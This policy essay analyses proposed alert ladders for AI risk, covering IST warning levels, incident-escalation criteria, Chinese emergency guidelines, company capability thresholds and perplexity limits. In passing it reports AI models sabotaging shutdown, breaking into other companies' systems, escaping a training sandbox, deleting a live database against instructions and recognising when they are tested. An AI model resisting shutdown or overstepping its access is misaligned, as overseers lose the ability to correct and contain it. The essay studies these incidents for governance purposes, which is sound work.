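The paper refers to five levels but lists six, presumably because Level 0 is the absence of a warning. A typical Level 1 finding comes from Palisade Research, which tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down during a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials.

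The authors cite DEFCON, Britain's terrorism threat levels and the WHO's pandemic phases as models, but they do not say what actions each level requires or who would declare it. A minister told that the level had risen from yellow to orange would not know whether to call a meeting or close a data centre. The authors plan to publish concrete measures later.

They also acknowledge that by Level 4, the systems may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can respond. In the terms used earlier, d + a could exceed L at the levels where a response matters most.

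### Which level fits the evidence of 2026

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but their evidence already supported at least Level 2 in February 2026. They reported that all seven indicators had appeared across experiments, academic research and real deployments. That does not show that people have lost control. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges in its web summary, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist".

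Later incidents fit Level 3 best. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other services, and in October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In many of these cases, a model met a restriction and found a way around it, which is a consistent pattern at two developers.

Level 1 covers controlled tests. Many of the incidents happened during tests, but a test that reaches another company's servers is no longer under control, so it does not belong at Level 1.

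There is also a case for Level 4, whose full description includes systems that operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms. This fits the July incident fairly well. The wording also leaves unclear whether one trigger is enough or several must occur together. If measurable harm alone were enough, a single damaging incident could turn the whole scale red. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the problem can still be reversed. OpenAI and Anthropic were both able to stop the activities involved, which points to Level 3.

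Some of the indicators are too broad for this purpose. The paper counts insecure code written by AI as goal misgeneralisation, and cites an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Insecure code is a real problem, but human programmers write it too. If every flawed file counted as an incident, incidents in real use would already be widespread, and the level could be red for reasons that have little to do with losing control.

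### Whether the level could ever fall

The IST scale has no rule for moving down. To see why this matters, let ℓ(e) be the level that an event e supports on its own, and tₑ the time when it happened. If every past event counts, the level at time t is

A(t) = max ℓ(e) over all events with tₑ ≤ t.

This level can never fall, because events are added to the list but never removed. If only events from the last w months count, the condition becomes t − w < tₑ ≤ t, and the level can fall. With a 12-month window, for example, the July break-in would stop counting in July 2027. The authors do not specify a window.

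A return to Level 0 is unlikely, since it requires a period in which nobody observes any indicator, even in a laboratory. Researchers deliberately try to provoke these behaviours, and they will probably keep succeeding with some model. Several findings on the same indicator are also enough for Level 2, so a government could raise its own alert level by funding more safety research, even if the danger hadn't changed. A better rule would count research findings separately from incidents in real use, and lower the level once developers had fixed the cause of an incident and shown that the fix worked.

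### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked which AI incidents need an international response. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
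4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The authors then applied the test to ten incidents, some of them groups of related events.

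| Result | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Countries need to coordinate | State-linked hackers' use of Claude for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | Countries should share information or offer help | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
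| Discard (3) | No international response | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; an alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

A discarded incident can still be extremely serious. The ricin plot was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the targeting systems fell under the military exclusion. In the school shooting, AI was a possible way to detect the danger but not a cause of it.

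The fourth criterion made the biggest difference. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, but together they could reach 4 or 5. An assessor who looked at them one at a time would never escalate the case. European financial regulators already require firms to assess computer failures together when they share a root cause.

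The results do not measure accuracy, because the authors designed the test, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes without an independent set of right answers. They admit that other assessors might decide differently. The severity ratings are a weak point. The authors report that, once they had grouped the events, the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity criterion, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding up those scores, so the decision to escalate relied partly on judgement.

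The test also applies to individual incidents, not to the overall level of danger. Two escalations in one week would produce two requests for coordination, but no warning level would show that the week was unusually dangerous.

### Why confirmed harm comes too late

Many reporting rules apply only after someone has suffered harm. For some dangers this means that the report can't arrive in time. Suppose a developer discovers at time 0 that a thief has copied a model's weights, and the thief uses the model to cause a disaster at time H. If officials must wait for confirmed harm, then d ≥ H. But anyone who wants to prevent the disaster must act before it happens, so L ≤ H. Since acting takes some time, a > 0 and

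d + a > H ≥ L.

The rule always fails, no matter how quickly officials work after the disaster. The developer may never learn about the harm, because the thief is running the model on other computers.

Gomez and colleagues propose escalating before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. They cite as precedent a WHO rule requiring countries to report any case of smallpox.

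They argue that current laws mostly lack such triggers. On their reading of California's Senate Bill 53, the removal of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger they found that requires no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. They also read the European Union's AI Act as requiring harm for all four kinds of "serious incident", with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights.

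*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Californian law requires a report within 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule may require companies to report some dangers before they cause harm. But if the deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, it makes some reports faster without covering any new kind of event. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A theft of model weights might count as such a breach before anyone misuses the model, so the Code may cover some early dangers that the Act's own definition misses. However, a thief could be running the model within hours, well before the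 report is due.

Triggers that don't require harm will cause more false alarms, since many thefts and break-ins lead to no harm. These false alarms can be acceptable if filing a report takes little effort and the possible loss is large, as the earlier comparison of costs and losses showed. They are much harder to justify when the response is expensive, such as shutting down data centres.

### Harms that would keep the alarm on

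Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Users in many countries are affected every week, so the criteria for spread across borders are always met. Officials must either keep an alert in place permanently, as happened with the yellow level of the US terrorism alerts, or leave a problem affecting half a million people outside the warning system.

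The proposed solution comes from finance, where banks expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, let r(t) be the rate of a harm, b its baseline and k the tolerated increase. The alarm goes off when

r(t) > b(1 + k).

With a baseline of 0.07% and a hypothetical tolerance of 20%, the alarm would go off when the rate rose above 0.084%. An alarm would then mean something had changed, and it could stop when the rate came back down.

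Whether the alarm goes off depends on the choice of baseline. If regulators reset the baseline b every year and the rate rises by 15% a year, the alarm never goes off, although the rate doubles in five years. A fixed baseline would set it off in the second year. Regulators would probably also need a limit on the total number of people at risk, because that number doubles if the number of users doubles and the rate stays the same. They should not treat a tolerance as a statement that the existing harm is acceptable.

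Developers do not yet measure these harms the same way. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Anthropic found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues want common definitions first, then continuous monitoring, and only then tolerances.

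Even perfect data from developers would miss some threats. In a summary of the project, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado note that intelligence agencies and investigative journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

### China's severity levels and phases

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI in September 2025. It had opened a two-week consultation on a draft in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security*. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks. They rank severity by factors such as how important the affected services and data are and how much businesses lose, according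 to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

The four severity levels rate how bad an incident is. They are unrelated to the four phases of emergency response, which are stages of work and come from China's general Emergency Response Law. The table gives examples that Zhang and colleagues suggest for AI.

| Phase | Examples for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Capability thresholds with safeguards planned in advance; channels for reporting to government |
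| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; watching for suspicious requests and for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restricting or suspending dangerous models; fixing flaws; informing authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that do not seek to assign blame; updated policies; drills based on past incidents |

Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies fit the first two phases. A developer prepares by setting thresholds and planning safeguards, and monitors by testing its models at set intervals. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require such policies, along with tests for catastrophic risks, before companies can register a model for public use. They compare these tests to the China Earthquake Administration's monitoring of seismic activity.

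This argument is stronger for prevention than for monitoring. A capability test is more like a map of geological faults than a seismometer, because it shows where a large earthquake could occur but can't detect one that is under way. Emergency monitoring also needs evidence of what models are doing, such as break-ins, thefts and misuse. Zhang and colleagues include some of this in their second phase, but it lies largely outside the thresholds. They agree that the last two phases need additional measures.

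China also has a voluntary model for such policies. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with two kinds of line. A yellow line is an early warning indicator, and a model that approaches one needs stronger protection and more oversight. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. The two lines divide models into three zones, much as Google's alert thresholds and critical capability levels do. The colours resemble those of a public warning system but apply to individual models, so one model in China could be in the red zone while another is in the green.

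Few Chinese developers have published anything comparable. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, three promised to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. Several non-Chinese signatories had not either.

Chinese authorities have shown that they can act quickly without a numbered warning level. In early 2026, companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. Like a real alert, this response came from a recognised authority, addressed a current danger and required specific people to change what they did. But it covered only one product rather than the AI industry as a whole.

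### When an incident becomes an emergency

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate risks. Governments and others lacked a common framework for analysing loss-of-control risks, and there was no clear consensus on the best warning signs.

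Since then, OpenAI has introduced its rule that staff must pause a suspected security breach if they cannot rule it out within 30 minutes. The rule sets a threshold for one company's own systems, but not for when a government should step in or when several companies should act together. Reporting deadlines do not set that threshold either, because an official who receives a report still has to decide whether it describes an emergency.

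Setting a threshold for "loss of control" is difficult partly because experts use the term for very different events. The EU's Code of Practice includes losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the difference with a coding system that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. That arguably meets the EU definition, but not the stricter one. A threshold based on the EU definition would be crossed often, while the stricter definition might not be met until a response was hopeless.

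*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Developers would have to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument as an incident within 24 hours. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. If such a person then did so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if nobody had used the exploit in an attack. A government agency could coordinate containment and later require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

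This rule is attractive because the developer knows in advance what counts as a reportable incident. However, a developer could reduce the number of reportable incidents by making vague claims, so the agency would have to check the case before relying on it. The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it would have missed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests. Ortega notes, though, that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

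Governments also need people who will notice when a trigger is met. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government write plans with "red-lines" or "triggers" for specific AI emergencies, hold regular drills, staff a hotline and place inspectors inside AI companies, as at nuclear plants. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, employees are alarmed by a system that is accelerating AI research tenfold, but they don't know whom to contact.

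### Classes of loss of control

Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction.

The authors reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They placed each on a scale from 0 to 100 using

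s = 100 × log₁₀(D) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

where D is the damage in dollars and $550 trillion marks the top. The line between Deviation and Bounded is $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted version of a US government threshold for national-level events. It falls at

s = 100 × 9.15 ÷ 14.74 ≈ 62.

None of the 12 scenarios counts as a Deviation, because even the least expensive would cost about $30 billion. Severity and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm) were meant to be separate grades, but both are based on the same dollar estimate. The grades therefore cannot distinguish a costly event that ends quickly from an equally costly one that nobody can stop.

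These degrees form a severity scale, like INES, and have the same drawback in an emergency. Suppose an AI system copied itself to computers in several countries an hour ago and has done no damage yet. Judged by its cost so far, this is a Deviation, but officials would have to respond to what it might do next, which they could only guess. The scale's middle class also runs from $1.4 billion almost to the top, a factor of nearly 400,000, so no single plan could suit every event in it.

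In the same work, Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", which is much closer to an alert state. In it, AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. This state applies to society as a whole and can exist before any incident, but it has no levels or measurable triggers. Stix and colleagues also expect society to enter it eventually and then have to hold off the danger indefinitely, so an alert triggered at that point might never end.

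*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) assigns responses to three classes of incident and distinguishes incidents in which AI systems deliberately resist control from accidents involving many interacting systems.

| Class | If an AI system resists control | If control fails by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More monitoring; isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches; human checkpoints |
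| 1 | Shutting down parts of networks; cutting off computing power; international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries |

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These are automatic measures set up in advance, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls. If a system resists, people would escalate deliberately, with authorisation at each step. Responders would have to eliminate the threat before relaxing containment, because dormant copies of the system could otherwise restart.

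Gruetzemacher's plan sets out responses but no triggers for them, because it doesn't cover how anyone would detect and verify an incident. This gap is serious at Class 2, where responding to a false alarm could itself be a disaster. If shutting down the power grid would cause a tenth of the loss it averted, officials would need to be more than 10% sure that the threat was real, and the plan gives them no way to judge that. The IST levels define triggers but lack responses.

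### Names and institutions without a ladder

At least one proposal takes its name and numbering from DEFCON. *AI Development Readiness Condition (AI-DRC)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a global scale from AI-DRC 5, for the earliest stages of AI, to AI-DRC 1, for imminent threats. It does not define the individual levels or set out what anyone should do at each. The scale also measures progress in AI, which rarely reverses, so the number would probably only move towards 1. The post received no comments and a score of −5.

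The US government now has a body that could plausibly run an alert system. President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, a week after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

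Those contacts could help in an emergency, particularly with companies that run power grids or hospitals. But consulting companies does not give each one a duty that begins at a declared level. As of December 2026, no government appears to have a public scale of alert levels for AI as a whole. A secret one could exist, since the United States does not publish its DEFCON level, but AI companies and infrastructure operators could act on a level only if they were told about it.

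## Whether company thresholds can be joined into one alert ladder

There is no public alert ladder for AI as a whole, and the companies' thresholds are the obvious material for building one. Doing so is difficult because there are several ways to combine findings about separate models into a single alert state.

### Every scheme against the five tests

The table puts each scheme through the five tests for an alert ladder.

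| Scheme | Describes a system | Moves both ways | Assigned actions | One visible authority | Fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane warnings | Yes: a stretch of coast | Yes: they end when the danger passes | Partly: local officials decide on evacuations | Yes: one centre for each area of sea | Yes: 36 hours ahead |
| Biosafety levels | No: a laboratory's precautions | Partly: reassessment can raise or lower them | Yes: for laboratory staff | Partly: national guidance, local decisions | No: revisions can take years |
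| INES | No: one event | Partly: ratings change as facts emerge | No: the IAEA rules out using it as a trigger | Yes: the country where the event happened | No: Fukushima's final rating took a month |
| US nuclear emergency classes | Yes: one plant | Yes: the class follows the plant's condition | Yes: for the plant and local authorities | Yes: the plant's operator | Yes: about 15 minutes to declare |
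| DEFCON | Yes: one command or all forces | Yes: levels fell after 1962 and 1973 | Yes: each command has plans | Yes: visible to the forces, if not the public | Yes: orders go straight to commanders |
| US terrorism colours | Yes: the country or one sector | Barely: never below yellow nationally | Partly: for police, not the public | Yes: one department | Doubtful: no set procedure for new information |
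| WHO pandemic phases | Yes: the world | Yes: a transition phase leads back down | Partly: each country sets its own | Yes: WHO | Mostly: two declarations in six weeks in 2009 |
| Anthropic's ASLs | No: safeguards on one model | Barely: removal is possible but unlikely | Yes: for Anthropic | Partly: public, but for one company | Yes: in force on release day in 2025 |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | No: one model | No: models rarely lose abilities | Partly: no Critical standard written in advance | Partly: public, but for one company | Yes: new limits within a day in August |
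| Google DeepMind's CCLs | No: one model | No: later models usually stay above the line | Partly: Google plans its response after an alert | No: the framework names no decision-maker | Partly: full tests can wait until outside release |
| Shanghai's yellow and red lines | No: one model | No: they also track ability | Partly: more oversight, then possible limits | No: a voluntary framework | Unclear: no fixed deadlines |
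| IST warning levels | Yes: AI in general | No: no rule for moving down | No: none yet | No: nobody declares them | No: at Level 4, systems may outpace people |
| Incident escalation test | No: one incident or group | No: it gives a decision, not a state | Partly: coordinate or share information | No: no body runs it | Partly: it can act before harm |
| China's AI incident levels | No: one incident | No: they rate severity | Partly: response phases exist, separate from the levels | Partly: national guidelines | Unclear: some factors need time to measure |
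| Degrees of loss of control | No: one event | No: they rate damage | No: none | No: none | No: damage comes first |
| Gruetzemacher's classes | No: one incident | Partly: containment ends once the threat is gone | Partly: responses, but few named actors | No: none | No: no triggers |
| AI-DRC | Yes: AI worldwide | No: progress rarely reverses | No: none | No: none | No: undefined levels |

Hurricane warnings, nuclear emergency classes and DEFCON do best. The companies' schemes come with tests and duties but cover one model at a time, while the IST scale covers AI as a whole but has no duties attached. This raises the question of whether the companies' findings could be used to set the level on a system-wide scale.

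### The case for joining the levels

The companies largely worry about the same risks. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR surveyed in December 2025 cover chemical or biological weapons, at least ten cover cyberattacks, and six cover AI that automates or speeds up AI research. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, though Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to stop. These developers have already said in writing that a dangerous ability calls for a response, so an authority would not have to persuade them.

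Companies could measure some abilities the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through the core steps of a simulated biological attack, with and without access to a model. Suppose 10% succeed without help, 25% with one company's model and 40% with another's. The models then add 15 and 30 percentage points, and an authority could compare those figures even if the companies name their levels differently.

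Anthropic already publishes risk reports, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety documents for major models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to laws in New York and Illinois with similar core requirements and proposes a federal law based on all three. A shared ladder could therefore begin with documents that companies already write, with the gaps filled later.

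### The same word for different dangers

The definitions differ in ways that affect the result. METR's survey puts the companies' thresholds for biological and related weapons side by side, in the versions current at the time:

| Level | Who gets help | What the help must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining a weapon, and using it |
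| OpenAI, High | People with basic technical training | Creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | People with low to medium resources | Severe added harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Someone with a science education, or an expert | A known threat for the former, a novel one for the latter |
| Microsoft, Critical | Someone with little skill, or an expert | A known threat for the former, a highly dangerous novel one for the latter |

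A model that helps a science graduate grow a known pathogen but gives no useful help in spreading it could be High at OpenAI and still below Anthropic's threshold, which includes using the weapon. A model that makes it much easier for unskilled people to make and deliver a known weapon is Critical at Microsoft but could be only High at OpenAI, where Critical requires either a new kind of threat or a system that can complete the work without people.

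A conversion table could partly solve the problem of joining company thresholds. Nuclear regulators in different countries manage with classes that only roughly match. But someone would have to settle disputes over the table, and each company would have a reason to argue for the lower rung.

A harder problem is that many companies have not published thresholds. METR found that twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published a policy, and only nine of those policies had capability thresholds. If an authority treated the other eleven companies as lowest-level, a developer could make its models look less dangerous by publishing nothing. Recording these companies' level as unknown and testing their models where possible would be safer.

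Finally, a ladder based only on ability would soon get stuck at a high level. If OpenAI's Critical finding on Astra had set the level on a shared ladder, it would probably still be at the top, whatever safeguards OpenAI added, because Astra has not become worse at hacking. Deleting a model doesn't help much either if a rival has an equally capable one or someone has published its weights.

### Why a company might keep quiet

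A company that declares a high level may have to delay a product and spend more on security, and it may alarm its investors. If it stays silent and something goes wrong, other people bear most of the loss. Let s be the share of the averted loss that would have fallen on the company, and let C, L and p be the cost, loss and probability in the earlier rule for raising an alert. Society gains from a declaration when p is above C/L. The company gains only when

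p > C/(sL).

If C/L is 2% and the company would bear a tenth of the loss, its own threshold is 20%. If the company estimated the danger at 10%, it would have a selfish reason to say nothing, even though a declaration would be well worth its cost to everyone else.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and called the competitive cost "real". Companies sometimes declare possible dangers anyway. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. A declaration can also be good advertising, since a model that is dangerously good at finding software flaws is probably also good at ordinary programming.

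A shared ladder would change these incentives. If one company's finding led to restrictions on everyone, a company that declared a higher level would lose less ground to its rivals. However, a company that had fallen behind could gain by declaring one too readily, because the restrictions would also slow the leader. Both problems are reasons to require companies to report their evidence and to have someone else decide what level it supports.

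### Three rules, three answers

Suppose three fictional developers have agreed on a common scale of ability from 0 to 3, and outside testers have measured how often misuse attempts get past each developer's safeguards.

| Developer | Ability of its best model | Attempts that get past safeguards | Ability × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Birch | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Cedar | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

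There are at least three plausible ways to set the shared level:

- Take the highest ability. Aster is at 3, so the level is 3.
- Count the developers that have crossed the top threshold. Only Aster has, so the level is 1.
- Weight by the weakest safeguards, by multiplying each ability by the share of attempts that get through and rounding the largest result. Cedar's 1.8 gives a level of 2.

The rules also give different results for the next two months. In the second month, Cedar improves its safeguards so that only 20% of attempts get through. In the third month, Birch's new model reaches 3, and its safeguards stay the same.

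| Month | Highest ability | Number at the top | Weakest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The result under the highest-ability rule never changes, and the count rises in the third month. Only the weighted rule counts Cedar's repairs in its favor, so that rule is the closest to an alert state.

It also has the weakest arithmetic. The levels are in order, but nobody has shown that the steps between them are equal. If each level were ten times as dangerous as the last, the spacing INES was designed to have, levels 2 and 3 might count as 10 and 100. In the first month Aster would then score 100 × 0.1 = 10 and Cedar 10 × 0.9 = 9, so Aster would become the most urgent case. The choice of spacing, which no developer's policy settles, would change which company an authority sends its inspectors to.

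False alarms cause trouble for the highest-ability rule as well. If six developers each have an independent 5% chance of a mistaken top-level finding in a given period, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

If the period is three months, the ladder would reach its top level by mistake about once a year. Requiring top-level findings from two developers would cut the chance to about 3%, but when one developer really had crossed the threshold, the alert would have to wait for a second. If the developers use similar tests, their mistakes will tend to coincide, so a second finding would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

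The 5% is only an illustration, and the real rate may be worse. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them. *After Mythos*, a policy memo on AI and national security by Rosen and Covino, says that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This can cause the opposite mistake, where a dangerous model looks safe. For both reasons, one company's finding is better used to trigger an urgent outside check than a full alert.

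### One number for every company?

A shared measure would remove the need to convert between companies' definitions. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give keeping people in control as the reason both to build AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

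Their suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, where lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began resolving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

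Such a limit could matter very soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The speed-up could partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss, since the company admits that its test text is small.

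Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss by itself would make a poor limit. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, loss covers only the first stage of training and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures from Kaplan's reply, with scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

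| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-best score. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. OpenAI's own data also suggest that loss is a poor measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart.

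Kaplan also argued that developers could move the number through how they train and test models, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this also held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

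Comparing companies is also hard because each measures loss on its own private code and splits text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,000 fragments, its average loss is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 1,300, its average is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and in reply to Davidmanheim's objection, OpenAI staff said that adjusting was not hard. The companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and someone outside the companies to hold it.

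The essay by Altman and Brockman leaves out what the first limit is, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair for the essay as it stands, though Pachocki did propose a concrete condition: developers should not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone.

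Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, instead of limiting the models themselves. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. The limit would cover reinforcement learning, but officials would have to audit how companies label their projects.

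Perplexity could still be a useful input to a ladder. A sudden change in its trend would be a good reason to test more often, even if the companies' scores were not comparable. But it measures only one aspect of what models can do. The best score so far can also only improve, so an alert level based on it could never go down, just like one based on the highest capability level.

### What a workable ladder would need

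The state of the system at time t should depend on four kinds of evidence:

A(t) = f(H, S, I, T),

where H is the capability findings, S the condition of the safeguards, I recent incidents and T current threats, such as a hostile group trying to steal a model. All four can change over time, but S, I and T can improve within weeks, which gives the ladder a way down. A model with great hacking ability also matters more in a week when intelligence agencies learn that someone is trying to steal it.

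Some safeguard data already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research AI systems perform, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have its outside evaluators check safety practices and report incidents. Similar figures from other developers would be much more useful for an alert than another set of capability levels.

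Someone would have to bring the evidence together. In their memo, Rosen and Covino propose that the White House make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the "fusion point" where the government combines information about AI risk. The ODNI would contribute secret intelligence on threats, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would contribute companies' risk reports and outside evaluations. The ODNI would then send warnings to federal agencies and industry through channels with suitable levels of secrecy. They also propose warning indicators tied to set responses, such as tighter export controls, and an emergency council that would meet once an incident passed a defined level of severity.

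This plan comes close to a ladder but does not settle who declares the state. It also calls for CAISI to test models that companies use only internally, which covers a gap in the companies' reporting. OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, limits its incident reports to "deployed models". Read literally, that could have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face the following month, which happened during tests. Under the blueprint, CAISI would evaluate models and recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also argues that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company, but companies would still make those decisions if CAISI could only advise them and not declare an alert state.

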